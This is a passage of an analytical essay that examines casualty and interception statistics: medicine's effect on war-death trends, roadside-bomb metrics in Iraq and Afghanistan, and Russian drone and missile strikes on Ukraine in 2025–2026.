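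Improvements in medicine are therefore a serious objection to claims about total deaths since 1946 or the number of wars above a death threshold, but a weak one to the claim that an average person is less likely to be killed or wounded in battle now than in the 1940s.

### Wars in poorer countries

Recent wars were mostly civil wars in poorer countries, and Fazal acknowledges that rich countries benefited far more from medical progress. She argues that care improved in poorer countries too, through aid-funded vaccination programmes and through evacuation and treatment by the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières. She adds that some Syrian rebels had body armour. These examples make an improvement plausible but don't show how large it was.

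The world ratio of wounded to killed is an average over all wars. Suppose that a tenth of battle deaths occur in forces with a ratio of 10:1 and the rest in poorer forces still at 3:1. The average is then 4.7 casualties per death, compared with 4 before, and a 50% fall in deaths becomes a 41% fall in casualties. For casualties to fall by only Fazal's 20%, the ratio in the poorer forces would have to reach about 5:1. Nobody can rule that out, but the American figures are not evidence for it.

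Civilians may have benefited even less. In *War and demise*, published by Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory asks how far wounded civilians get along the military evacuation chain before they are diverted to civilian hospitals, which are often less advanced.

### Counting the wounded

Fazal's correction depends on the ratio of wounded to killed in the past and in the present, and both are uncertain. The historical figure of 3:1 may be too low. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, February 26, 2021* (2021), a historian's blog post, gives about 3:1 for the British at Waterloo and 3.5:1 for the Prussians, but 4.6:1 for the Union army at Gettysburg and roughly 5:1 for the French in one of Napoleon's victories. If the old ratio was 5:1, a rise to 10:1 multiplies casualties per death by 1.8 instead of 2.75. Records for the losing side often lump the dead, wounded and captured together,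 because the losers could not count the bodies on the field.

Old records can also cause the opposite error. If a record lists men who later died in hospital as wounded, the ratio understates lethality. At a wounded-to-killed ratio of 5:1, if a fifth of the wounded died later, two in six casualties died rather than one. In that case, medicine has since saved more lives than the ratio suggests.

Modern counts differ in whom they include. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within 72 hours, and military doctors often leave them out of their statistics, which turns a wounded-to-killed ratio of 10:1 into 5:1. The British Ministry of Defence's *study shows dramatic improvement in survival rates for battlefield casualties* (2015) reports 2,792 casualties over a decade, of whom 608 died. That is 3.6 survivors per death, about the same as for the Prussians at Waterloo, although British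 military medicine had improved since 1815. The British count probably leaves out light wounds. Police records of American assaults have the same problem.

The number of medical evacuations can't replace a count of the wounded. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, battle injuries accounted for 18% of American medical evacuations from Iraq and 24% of those from Afghanistan.

### Replies from defenders of the decline

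One possible defence is that the decline is too large for any plausible correction to remove. Pinker made this argument about deaths from famine and disease in *Response to the book review symposium*. He wrote that tripling or quadrupling his estimate of war deaths would barely narrow the gap between societies with and without a state. The same reasoning could apply to the wounded.

Fazal summarises the long-run claim as a fall in war's share of all deaths from 15% to 3%. A rise in the ratio of wounded to killed from under 2:1 to over 6:1 implies that each war death now represents at least 2.3 times as many casualties as it used to. Using that minimum, today's 3% is equivalent to about 7% at the old survival rates, which is still less than half of 15%. But the high figure for early societies is disputed. Mogensen reports that one of the samples behind it averaged 14%, and that the anthropologist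 Douglas Fry got 7% after removing cases he considered unrepresentative. With both corrections the decline would disappear, although Fry's remaining sample is very small and nobody knows how many people survived their wounds in prehistoric fighting.

Defenders of the claim that war has declined since 1945 also have to show that the change is more than luck. Very large wars are rare but account for many of the deaths, so a few decades without one are weak evidence of a decline. Mogensen describes a study by Cirillo and Taleb of 565 conflicts over 2,000 years that could not reject the hypothesis of no change. Spagat and van Weezel replied that such a test would easily miss a recent change. If a coin lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30% of the time for the next 65, the whole series can still look like flips of a fair coin.

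### The costs of survival

Fazal's later work is more about survivors. Her book *Military Medicine and the Hidden Costs of War* (2024) covers American wars from the Civil War to Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Butola's review, *The causality, casualties, and cost of war* (2026), she argues that governments account for deaths and equipment before a war but overlook the decades of disability, treatment and pensions that follow.

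The formula for total harm should therefore count wounds that victims survive. Suppose that a non-fatal wound does a fifth as much harm as a death. Then 4,000 casualties do as much harm as 1,600 deaths if three people are wounded for each one killed, and as much as 1,091 deaths if ten are. In this example, better survival cuts deaths by 64% but total harm by only 32%.

Fazal, in *Military Medicine and the Changing Costs of War*, also warns that the burden of war looks smaller than it is, and that this makes the world more dangerous. If she is right, lower lethality may lead to more wars, which would cancel part of its benefit. This is plausible for the United States, where many polls on support for war mention only deaths, but the effect would be hard to separate from the other reasons governments go to war.

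### Battle deaths in 2025

Recent figures are evidence against the claim that war is declining, even without a correction for better medicine. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths, the most since 1992. Better medicine should have lowered both numbers.

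Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which uses the same data, calls these deaths battle-related and compares the total with 188,000 in 2024. But the total includes 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence against civilians, up from 14,200 according to PRIO's *Conflict trends*, mainly because of massacres in Sudan. Deaths from one-sided violence rose by more than the total did, so if the 2024 figure covers the same categories, deaths in fighting fell slightly. The wounded-to-killed ratio of soldiers is of little use for massacres, because the attackers can kill the wounded too.

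The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, about 62% of all battle-related deaths worldwide. At a wounded-to-killed ratio of 3:1, that would mean about 379,000 casualties, counting both dead and wounded, and at 10:1 more than a million. Neither ratio fits exactly, since the deaths include civilians, some killed in air attacks far from the front.

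## Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a homemade bomb. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents mostly hid IEDs in or beside roads, where a passing vehicle, a soldier's foot or a signal from the bomber set them off. Shell (2017), in *How the IED Won*, attributes 60% of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan to these bombs. In 2006 the Pentagon created the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) to counter them. Officials often described its progress with two ratios: the share of bombs that troops found and cleared, and the number of bombs per casualty.

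Neither ratio reflects how many bombs there were, and in Iraq the number grew more than a hundredfold between 2003 and 2006.

### What the ratios measure

JIEDDO counted an incident whenever a planted bomb exploded or troops found it first. Each planted bomb is an attempt, and the ratios are

share found and cleared = bombs found and cleared / (bombs found and cleared + bombs exploded)

incidents per casualty = incidents / (troops killed + troops wounded)

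The share of bombs found and cleared is a catch rate, and it leaves out bombs that were never found and never exploded. *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* (Grant, 2010) reports that JIEDDO acknowledged there might be a significant number of these.

A higher number of incidents per casualty is better for the troops. Its inverse, casualties per incident, is the success rate multiplied by severity, the average number of people hurt by each bomb that hurts anyone. The military news site StrategyPage (2010) reports that in Iraq in 2006, about 8% of bombs caused casualties and it took about five bombs to cause one casualty. That is 0.2 casualties per bomb, so each bomb that hurt anyone hurt about 2.5 people on average.

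Officials did not always count IED attacks the same way. In a 2008 report, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee used "IED attack" only for bombs that exploded. If troops find half of all bombs before they explode, five such attacks per casualty equal ten incidents per casualty, counting both found and exploded bombs.

### Iraq

In September 2008 JIEDDO's director, General Thomas Metz, told Congress that its success had been dramatic. He said that each bomb caused more than one casualty in June 2003, but that insurgents now had to plant more than nine to cause one (Metz 2008). This comparison credits JIEDDO with any progress made before it existed, since it was created in 2006, although it grew out of an earlier Army task force. A bigger problem with the comparison is that insurgents were planting far more bombs by 2008 than in June 2003.

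| | June 2003 | Late 2006 | Late 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents a month | 22 | 2,800 | 500 |
| Incidents per casualty | under 1 | about 5 | over 9 |
| Implied casualties a month | over 22 | about 560 | about 56 |

The first monthly count comes from Carr (2011), in *Defeating the IED*, and the other two come from Metz, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JIEDDO Winning “Strategic” IED Fight*. The last row gives casualties, calculated by dividing incidents by incidents per casualty. Between June 2003 and late 2006, the number of incidents per casualty rose about fivefold, but casualties still rose about 25-fold because there were so many more bombs.

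Casualties then fell by about 90% in two years. The improvement in casualties per bomb alone would have reduced them from 560 a month to 311, and the drop in the number of bombs alone would have reduced them to 100. Because the two factors multiply, a logarithmic scale is a fair way to divide the fall between them, and on that scale the drop in the number of bombs accounts for about three quarters of it.

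These figures are rough. *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts 40 Americans killed and 305 wounded by IEDs in the first nine months of 2009. That is about 38 casualties a month, close to the estimate for late 2008. The same report gives an average of 336 wounded a month for 2004 to 2008, so 560 may be too high even for the worst months. If it is, there were already more than five attacks per casualty in 2006, and the drop in the number of bombs explains even more of the later fall in casualties. Shell reports a larger improvement, from 5 to 20 attacks per casualty, but even that would have left casualties at 140 a month if the number of bombs had not dropped.

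The share of bombs that troops found and cleared barely changed while casualties were falling. According to Miles, troops cleared 767 of 1,560 bombs (49%) in October 2007, and 763 exploded. Metz later put the share at about 50% in the DVIDS military news report *Various Factors Reduce Roadside Bomb Attacks, General Says*. Over roughly the next year, the number of bombs fell by two thirds.

### Why there were fewer bombs in Iraq

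Shell dates the start of the decline to June 2007, six months into the "surge", which increased American troop numbers by 15%. In the same month, Sunni tribesmen began working with American forces against the insurgents, a change known as the Awakening. The House subcommittee also lists a new counterinsurgency strategy, stronger Iraqi security forces and a ceasefire by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr.

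Metz partly credited better technology and operations against the people who financed, built and planted the bombs. Shell reports that operations supported by JIEDDO killed or captured 691 "high-value terrorists" in 18 months, but found it hard to separate their effect from that of the surge and the Awakening.

Some evidence suggests that bombings declined because the insurgency as a whole did. According to CENTCOM (2008), the American military command for the region, attacks of all kinds fell from about 1,200 a week in June 2007 to about 200 a week a year later, a drop of 83%. Roadside-bomb attacks fell less, by 70%. If measures aimed at bombs had been the main cause, bomb attacks should have fallen faster than shootings and mortar attacks. Carr, a Marine officer who had worked on countering IEDs in Iraq, also concluded that the bombs lost their influence because the insurgency was defeated.

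The explanations overlap, because local people who turned against the insurgents also told troops where the bombs were. Better armour and jammers still saved lives, and the improvement from five to nine incidents per casualty is large. But the House subcommittee warned in 2008 that this ratio was arguably not a good indicator of success if the enemy could plant enough bombs to cause as many casualties or more.

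JIEDDO hoped to make bombing so costly and risky that insurgents would turn to something else. Shell compares a $265 bomb with the $525,000 armoured vehicle it could disable. At $265 per bomb, if insurgents needed 20 bombs per casualty instead of 5, each casualty would cost them $5,300 instead of $1,325, which they could probably still afford.

### Afghanistan

In Afghanistan the number of bombs kept growing. *Improvised Bombs* (2008) quotes JIEDDO's annual report as saying that their use against American forces reached an all-time high in fiscal year 2007. Homeland Security Research's *Counter-IED Efforts Less Than 50% Effective* later put the increase since 2007 at 350%. Insurgents planted 14,661 bombs in 2010, over 60% more than in 2009, according to Defence IQ's *IED Hit Rate Demands More Action Against the Human Network* (2011).

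| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | about 9,100 | 14,661 | – |
| Share found and cleared | about 44% (July) | just over 50% (March to May) | 55% (June) |
| American casualties from IEDs | 1,370 | about 3,600 | 3,734 |
| American casualties per 100 incidents | 15 | 25 | – |

The casualty figures come from IPS's *How the U.S. Quietly Lost the IED War in Afghanistan* (2012), a critical analysis by the journalist Gareth Porter. The share for July 2009 combines Grant's count of 450 explosions with the figure of just over 800 incidents from the GAO, the American government's audit office. The share for June 2011 comes from the coalition command, as reported by DVIDS.

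Troops found and cleared a larger share of bombs each year, but this improvement was small compared with the growth in the number of bombs. Between July 2009 and spring 2010, the share that exploded fell from about 56% to about 49%. By the break-even formula, about 15% more bombs would offset that decline. The annual number of bombs grew by 60%, and American casualties rose 2.6-fold in 2010.

Casualties per incident also rose, by about 60% in the table, so more bombs and more casualties per bomb contributed about equally to the increase in casualties. Shell gives a smaller increase, from one casualty per 14 attacks to one per 11. One reason for the difference may be that the table divides American casualties by all bombs in the country, including those that hit Afghans or allied troops. The United States sent many more soldiers in 2010, so a larger share of the bombs would have hit Americans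 even if the bombs were no more effective.

Troop numbers do not seem to fully explain the rise in effective attacks in Afghanistan. At a 2009 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Defeating the Improvised Explosive Device (IED) and Other Asymmetric Threats* (2010), Representative Rob Wittman said that these attacks had increased much faster than the number of coalition troops.

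### Foot patrols

In late 2009 the coalition commander, General Stanley McChrystal, ordered more patrols on foot. He wanted soldiers to win the trust of Afghans, who would then tell them where the bombs were. But a bomb that might only have damaged an armoured vehicle can kill or maim soldiers on foot.

Insurgents adapted quickly, according to JIEDDO figures reported by Porter. The number of bombs aimed at foot patrols rose from 71 in September 2009 to 228 in January 2010. The number that caused casualties rose from 21 in October 2009 to an average of 40 a month between March and December 2010. Over those ten months, IEDs wounded an average of 316 Americans a month, 2.5 times as many as in the previous ten months.

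Porter's own figures cast doubt on his claim that attacks on foot patrols were the main reason for the rise in casualties. There were about 190 more wounded a month, but only 19 more attacks a month that hurt soldiers on foot, so each of those additional attacks would have had to wound ten people to explain the whole increase. At 2.5 casualties per attack, the Iraqi average for 2006, they would explain only a quarter of it. Most of the rest probably came from the larger number of bombs and of American troops.

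Foot patrols had a clearer effect on the severity of injuries. Porter cites an Army task force that found twice as many triple amputations in 2010 as in the previous eight years combined. The task force also examined 194 amputations from 2010 and early 2011 and found that 88% resulted from IED attacks on foot patrols. A soldier who loses three limbs and one who recovers from a light wound each count as one casualty, so casualty counts understate how much worse the harm became.

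Afghans were slow to give the help that had been hoped for. They turned in about 3% of bombs in the first eight months of 2009, and less than 1% in the five months after June 2010. According to Common Dreams (2010), a former adviser to the American military had co-written a paper proposing tips from the population as a sign of progress. By that measure, the campaign was going badly, even as the share of all bombs found and cleared rose.

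### Declassified records from 2006 to 2014

*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, provides the best test of whether the bombs became less effective. It uses declassified American military records of 94,679 bombs from January 2006 to November 2014. Of these, 36,681 exploded. Troops cleared 43,420 after insurgents had planted them and found the other 14,578 in weapons caches.

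Of the planted bombs, 46% exploded, but the rate falls to 39% if caches are also counted. Including caches would therefore raise the share found and cleared from 54% to 61%, even though roads would be no safer.

Trebbi and colleagues looked at whether each bomb exploded and, if it did, whether it killed or wounded anyone, only damaged a vehicle, or had no effect. They then estimated the trend over time, adjusting for place and season.

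- The share of bombs that exploded did not fall. One statistical model found no significant trend, and another found a slight increase, equivalent to a rise from 37% to 40% over eight years.
- For coalition troops, the share of explosions that caused casualties showed no significant trend. The estimate is equivalent to a rise from 30% to 32.5%.
- For Afghan forces, who mostly travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, casualty rates were higher and appear to have risen somewhat.

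The overall share of explosions that caused casualties rose much more, to about 75% in the last years of the data, mainly because the mix of targets changed. Suppose explosions cause casualties 30% of the time against coalition troops and 75% of the time against Afghan soldiers without coalition support. If the Afghan share of targets goes from half to nine tenths, the overall rate rises from about 53% to about 71%, even though the rate for each group stays the same.

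The rates stayed flat even though the United States was spending about $4 billion a year on research and development against IEDs, plus $50 billion on armoured vehicles for the two wars. Trebbi and colleagues think the insurgents kept up with the new defences. When the coalition jammed radio signals, they switched to other triggers. When it pushed rollers in front of vehicles to set off pressure plates, they placed the explosive some distance behind the plate, so that it went off under the vehicle. They also built bombs with little or no metal to evade metal detectors.

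The paper models this as a contest in which the chance of a successful attack is

A / (A + D)

where A is the attackers' capability and D is the defenders'. If A is 40 and D is 60, attacks succeed 40% of the time. If both sides double their capability, the rate is still 40%, but if only the attackers do, it rises to 57%. A flat success rate is therefore no proof that the countermeasures were useless. It is no proof that they worked, either, and the researchers had no detailed data on when and where troops used them.

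The records also omit some bombs, including those that exploded when nobody was around. Trebbi and colleagues expect that reporting improved over time, which would have raised the recorded share of explosions. If they are right, bomb detection may have improved modestly even though the recorded trend is flat.

### Why officials and reporters saw progress

Several claims that the bombs were becoming less effective compared different seasons. *Effective Bomb Attacks Decline in Afghanistan* (Pellerin, 2011) reports that General Michael Oates, Metz's successor at JIEDDO, called the falling share of effective attacks "the most important thing". The share had dropped from 25% in August to 16% in January, while insurgents planted a steady 1,300 to 1,500 bombs a month. At 1,400 bombs a month, effective attacks would have dropped from 350 to 224. If insurgents planted the same number of bombs in both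 months, Oates was right to infer that fewer people were being hurt.

But the bombs became less effective every winter. Trebbi and colleagues explain that most full-time fighters, including the best bombmakers, left for Pakistan in the cold months. A comparison with the previous January would have been much better evidence of a lasting improvement. Oates himself warned that the national figure hid increases in deaths and injuries in the south and southwest.

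Grant also saw a marked improvement in JIEDDO's data on coalition casualties.

| | July and August 2009 | March to May 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explosions | 1,004 | 1,453 |
| Killed | 104 | 73 |
| Wounded | 570 | 732 |
| Casualties per 100 explosions | 67 | 55 |
| Deaths per 100 explosions | 10 | 5 |

He credits new armoured vehicles and perhaps more medical evacuation flights. He could be right even if the long-run findings of Trebbi and colleagues are correct. Their casualty rate counts an explosion that wounds five soldiers the same as one that wounds one, so it can stay the same even if the number of people hurt per explosion falls. But they also tested a ranking that puts deaths above wounds, and found no significant trend for coalition troops with that either. The fall in deaths between these months may have been temporary.

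Comparing the same month in different years avoids the seasonal problem. By CSIS's count, IEDs wounded 18 Americans in September 2008, 179 in September 2009 and 388 in September 2010. Total casualties were still rising, although the explosions of spring 2010 may have been less deadly on average.

Shell's finding that the share of bombs found and cleared rose from 40% to 60% is also hard to reconcile with the declassified records. He measures from the earliest months of the wars to the end of 2011, but the records start only in 2006, so much of the gain may have come before then.

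In Panjwai, a district near Kandahar where the Taliban began, the share of planted bombs that exploded fell from more than half in 2007 to about a quarter by 2012 or 2013. Attacks peaked around 2012, and by 2014 the insurgents had almost disappeared. Trebbi and colleagues argue that the rising share of bombs cleared, probably due to tips from residents, showed the government was winning several years before attacks declined. The number of attacks would not have revealed this, and neither would coalition casualties per explosion, which did not fall in Panjwai.

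### Ratios without the counts behind them

CSIS warned in 2010 that the same raw data could produce very different pictures of the wars. If an agency publishes only a metric, outsiders can't see how another calculation would change the result. CSIS called this "black box" analysis. It was harsher about proposals for new metrics with no worked example and no discussion of uncertainty, calling them an "empty box".

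In Grant's figures, deaths per explosion halved between summer 2009 and spring 2010, while casualties per explosion fell by 17% and wounded per explosion by 11%. An agency that published only the fall in deaths per explosion would be accurate, but it would give readers an exaggerated idea of the improvement. If it published the counts of explosions, killed and wounded, readers could work out all three rates.

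*CSIS's Afghanistan IED Metrics Report Does Not Tell the Whole Story*, a 2010 paper by two captains, Cuomo and Gorman, disputed an earlier CSIS analysis of the Afghan data. The dispute was possible because JIEDDO had released its figures. Data on severity were harder to get. According to Porter, the Army task force's published report left out the total numbers of amputations and traumatic brain injuries in Afghanistan.

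## Drones and missiles fired at Ukraine, 2025 to 2026

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities, power plants and ports with long-range drones and missiles. Each launch is an attempt, and the catch rate is the interception rate, meaning the share of launched weapons that Ukraine shoots down or disables by jamming. The data for Ukraine include monthly counts of launches, interceptions and hits, as well as estimates of how much explosive got past the defences, whereas officials often judged the fight against roadside bombs by ratios alone.

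This section relies mainly on the Ukraine Air War Monitor, a monthly newsletter by the data analyst Marcus Welsch. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, helps to publish it. Welsch takes launch figures from Ukrainian Air Force reports and checks them against other public sources.

### More launches, fewer drones let through

| | Drones launched | Interception rate | Not intercepted | Locations hit by drones |
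| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | – | 98% | just under 100 | – |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,077 | 979 |
| November 2025 | – | 84% | 884 | – |
| March 2026 | about 6,450 | 90% | 671 | 515 |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 89% | 722 | 595 |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 | 458 |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 571 | 485 |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 | – |

These figures are the Monitor's, except for the March launches and the number of drones not intercepted in July, which are calculated from its other numbers. Unmanned Airspace and Daily Sabah (2025) quote its figures for February and October 2025, and the November figures come from Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XI*.

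May 2026 was the record month for launches. Russia launched 42% more drones than in October 2025, but 41% fewer got past the defences, because the pass-through rate fell by 58%, from 20.3% to 8.5%. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, explains that interception rates rose faster than the number of drones. This is true only in the sense that the pass-through rate fell by a larger percentage than launches rose, since the interception rate itself rose by only 14%, from 80% to 91.5%. By the break-even formula, Russia would have had to launch about 12,700 drones in May, 140% more than in October, to get as many through as it did that month.

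Welsch credits better coordination and the wider use of interceptor drones, small drones used to attack larger ones. According to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the Ukrainian news site Texty, interceptor drones flew almost 55% more sorties in March than in February. In May they destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types.

Ukraine intercepted a larger share of drones in May than in any month since February 2025. But more than six times as many drones got through as in February 2025, partly because the share getting through rose from about 2% to 8.5%.

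Between June and July 2026, drone launches fell by 15%, but the share that got through rose by a third, from 9.9% to 13.2%. As a result, about 70 more drones got through in July than in June.

### The value of one percentage point

Welsch calculates that at May's level of attacks, raising the interception rate by one percentage point would stop about 75 more drones a month. At July's level, it would stop about 49. The number of additional drones stopped depends only on how many are launched, so it is the same whether the rate rises from 80% to 81% or from 98% to 99%.

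Ukraine's defence ministry wants to stop 95% of drones. If Russia launched as many as it did in May, about 375 a month would get through, 41% fewer than the 634 that got through in May. But if Russia doubled its launches, about 750 would get through even if Ukraine stopped 95%.

Welsch adds that stopping 75 more drones would prevent a corresponding number of strikes on civilian objects. That is probably too high, because he estimates that a quarter of the drones Ukraine failed to intercept in May missed their targets anyway. On that basis, one more percentage point of interception would prevent about 56 hits.

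### From unstopped drones to hits

Dividing the number of locations hit by the number of drones launched gives a rough success rate, which fell from 18.5% in October 2025 to 6.1% in May 2026, then rose to 8.4% in June. The pass-through rate alone is not enough, as June shows. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026) reports that 63 fewer drones got through than in May, but they hit 27 more locations.

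In the May issue, Welsch suggests that Russian drones become less accurate the more of them Russia launches. The evidence for this is mixed. For every 100 drones that got through, 91 locations were hit in October, 77 in March, 82 in April, 72 in May and 85 in June. May had the most launches and the lowest accuracy, but accuracy rose from March to April even though launches rose slightly.

These ratios don't match all of Welsch's own percentages. He says 2% of unintercepted drones missed in autumn 2025, but his counts for October imply 9%. Several drones can also strike the same building, so the number of locations hit may be lower than the number of hits. And Ukraine restricts reports of damage to avoid helping Russian planners, which makes the number of locations hit less reliable than the number of launches.

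### Unintercepted explosive

A cruise missile flies to its target much like an aircraft, while a ballistic missile climbs high and comes down steeply at great speed. Welsch says that the missiles Russia fires at Ukraine carry warheads of 400 to 500 kg and can have ten times the destructive power of a drone. Counting a drone and a missile as one attempt each therefore leaves out most of the difference in severity.

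The Monitor deals with this by estimating the total explosive carried by all the weapons that got through. For each type of weapon, that is

unintercepted explosive = launches × pass-through rate × explosive per weapon

| | April 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones not intercepted | 722 | 634 | about 640 |
| Cruise missiles launched | 91 | 120 | 253 |
| Cruise missile interception rate | 89% | 78% | 68% |
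| Ballistic missiles launched | 48 | 92 | 123 |
| Ballistic missile interception rate | 17% | 26% | 28% |
| Missiles of both types not intercepted | about 50 | about 94 | about 170 |
| Unintercepted explosive | 44 tonnes | 60 tonnes | 87 tonnes |

The April counts come from Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI*. The second-to-last row is calculated from the launches and interception rates.

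In May, fewer drones got through than in April, but the weight of explosive that got through rose by 36%. Welsch attributes the whole increase to missiles, and his counts support this. About 44 more missiles got through, carrying about 20 tonnes at 450 kg each. Drones carry a tenth as much, so 88 fewer of them reduced the total by about 4 tonnes. The net increase is about 16 tonnes, which matches the figure he reports.

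The interception rate for ballistic missiles rose from 17% to 26% in May. But Russia fired almost twice as many, so the number that got through rose from about 40 to 68.

In July, Russia launched 35% fewer drones than in May, but about the same number got through. The amount of unintercepted explosive rose to its second-highest level of the war, after the record of about 94 tonnes in October 2025. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, attributes the rise mainly to cruise missiles. Missiles made up 7% of July's launches and about 21% of the weapons that got through, but 72% of the destructive power. Drone launches had fallen for two months in a row, so someone following only the drone figures might have concluded that the attacks were easing.

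### Civilian casualties

Explosive weight is only a proxy for harm. The UN human rights office counted at least 274 civilians killed and 1,763 injured in May 2026, which Welsch describes as the highest monthly number of civilian casualties in four years. October 2025 therefore had fewer casualties than May 2026, although over 50% more explosive got through. The same warhead can kill dozens of people in an apartment block but may kill nobody if it hits a transformer at night.

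Welsch reports at least 377 civilians killed and 2,129 injured in July, and calls it the deadliest month of the air war. He doesn't attribute these numbers to the UN, and the CNN report he cites beside them is dated 26 July, before the month ended. His numbers may not be fully comparable with the UN's count for May.

Much of the killing in July happened on a few nights when Ukraine's drone defences did well. Russian strikes killed 30 people in Kyiv on the night of 2 July, and at least 21 people died in an attack on 6 July. In the large attacks around that time, Ukraine stopped 93 to 96% of drones and 95 to 100% of cruise missiles, well above the monthly averages. But it intercepted only 17% of ballistic missiles on 2 July and none on 6 July.

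Nationwide casualty totals probably include people killed by weapons that the Monitor's launch counts leave out, such as the glide bombs that Russian aircraft drop near the front. Dividing deaths by launches or by tonnes of explosive would therefore overstate how deadly each long-range drone or missile is.

Casualty counts leave out the damage to power and trade. Ukraine's generating capacity is down to around 12 gigawatts, according to Welsch, from about 54.5 before 2014. In July, Russian attacks hit 67 port facilities, and the agriculture ministry has forecast that wheat exports in 2026/27 could fall short of expectations by up to 53%. A winter without heating may also cause deaths later.

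### Jet-powered drones and the mix of attempts

Most of the drones that Russia launched up to May 2026 had propellers. Russia then began using many more jet-powered drones, which fly at around 400 km/h and give defenders less time to react (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August*). The defence publisher Janes (2026) estimated that jet-powered drones made up around 15% of Russia's long-range drones in June. By late November they were a majority.

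According to the General Staff, the headquarters of Ukraine's armed forces, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones from 22 to 28 November 2026, or about 273 a day (UA.News, *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*). Ukraine shot down 871 of the 1,126 jet-powered drones (77.4%) and stopped 91% of the rest, which included ordinary propeller drones and decoys.

With jet-powered drones at 59% of launches, the overall rate is

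0.59 × 77.4% + 0.41 × 91% = 83%

If jet-powered drones had made up only 20%, the same two rates would have given 88%.

| Jet-powered share of launches | Overall interception rate | Drones not stopped, out of 1,911 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 91% | 172 |
| 20% | 88% | 224 |
| 59% (actual) | 83% | 326 |
| 100% | 77% | 432 |

When the jet-powered share of drones rises from 20% to 59%, the overall interception rate falls by about five points and about 45% more drones get through, even though Ukraine is no worse at stopping either kind.

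The defenders seem to have been getting better. In October, Ukraine stopped 66% of jet-powered drones, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). If it had stopped the same share of them in the last week of November, its overall rate that week would have been about 76% instead of 83%. That week may not have been typical, though. On the night after it ended, Ukraine stopped 101 of 140 drones, or 72%, while the week's rates for jet-powered and other drones would have predicted 82% for that night's mix.

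The additional drones that got through endangered people regardless of the change in the mix. They were mostly the faster kind, since 255 of the 326 that Ukraine failed to stop that week were jet-powered. The breakdown is mainly useful for deciding how to respond. If interception had got worse for every kind of drone, Ukraine might need more crews or ammunition across the board, but here it mostly needs interceptors fast enough to catch jet-powered drones.

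### Drone attacks after July

*Росія намагається протиснути Київ каталізацією терору* (2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA and the group Information Resistance, gives a separate monthly count for the whole period of the change. The count includes decoys, and its numbers differ from the Monitor's, so the two series cannot be joined.

| 2026 | Drones launched | Interception rate | Not intercepted |
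| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 8,150 | 93.8% | 508 |
| June | 5,749 | 92.0% | 460 |
| July | 4,515 | 90.2% | 442 |
| August | 5,004 | 86.1% | 697 |
| September | 6,438 | 86.6% | 863 |
| October | 6,076 | 87.1% | 782 |
| November | 5,990 | 86.5% | 808 |

Russia launched 27% fewer drones in November than in May, but 59% more got through. The interception rate fell by about seven points, which more than doubled the share that got through, from 6.2% to 13.5%.

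OBOZ.UA also reports that in November Russia used more jet-powered drones and Ukraine stopped a larger share of them. The overall interception rate still fell slightly from October, possibly because the growing share of jet-powered drones outweighed the better defence against them.

### Decoys in the denominator

Many of the drones Russia launches are decoys, cheap aircraft meant to draw fire away from the armed ones. According to Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol X*, decoys made up about 40% of launches in October 2025. Their share was 35% in April 2026. Most published interception rates include decoys.

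Decoys raise the interception rate if defenders stop a larger share of decoys than of armed drones. Suppose Russia launches 1,000 armed drones and Ukraine stops 80%, so 200 get through. If Russia adds 600 decoys and Ukraine stops 95% of them, the overall interception rate rises to 86%, but 200 armed drones still get through.

Decoys can raise the rate while making the attack more harmful. If they use up so much ammunition that Ukraine stops only 75% of the armed drones, 250 of those get through instead of 200. The overall rate is still 82.5%, higher than it was without decoys.

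Decoys can also lower the interception rate. A crew that recognises a decoy and lets it fly on is right to do so, since this saves ammunition for an armed drone, but the rate falls if the decoy counts as a drone not intercepted.

The General Staff's figures for October 2026 exclude decoys. Ukraine stopped 4,859 of 6,473 armed Shahed-type drones, or 75%, and 1,614 got through. If decoys had made up 35% of all launches that month, as in April, and Ukraine had stopped 95% of them, the rate including decoys would have been 82%, but the same 1,614 armed drones would have got through.

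The rate that excludes decoys is clearly better for estimating harm, but the rate that includes them is still useful for planning ammunition, because crews may have to fire at decoys too.

### Ballistic missiles and the supply of interceptors

The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine intercepted eight ballistic and hypersonic missiles in September 2026, 11 in October and seven in November, for a total of 26. The Air Force hadn't disclosed how many Russia launched, but Frontline Data Lab, which works from public sources, estimated 331 over 83 days. That gives an interception rate of about 8%.

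This rate combines an official count with an outside estimate, so it is less certain than it looks. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number of launches, since the rate would be about 10% with 250 launches and 6.5% with 400. The article says that the other 92% reached their targets, but the data don't show this, because a missile that nobody intercepts can still miss.

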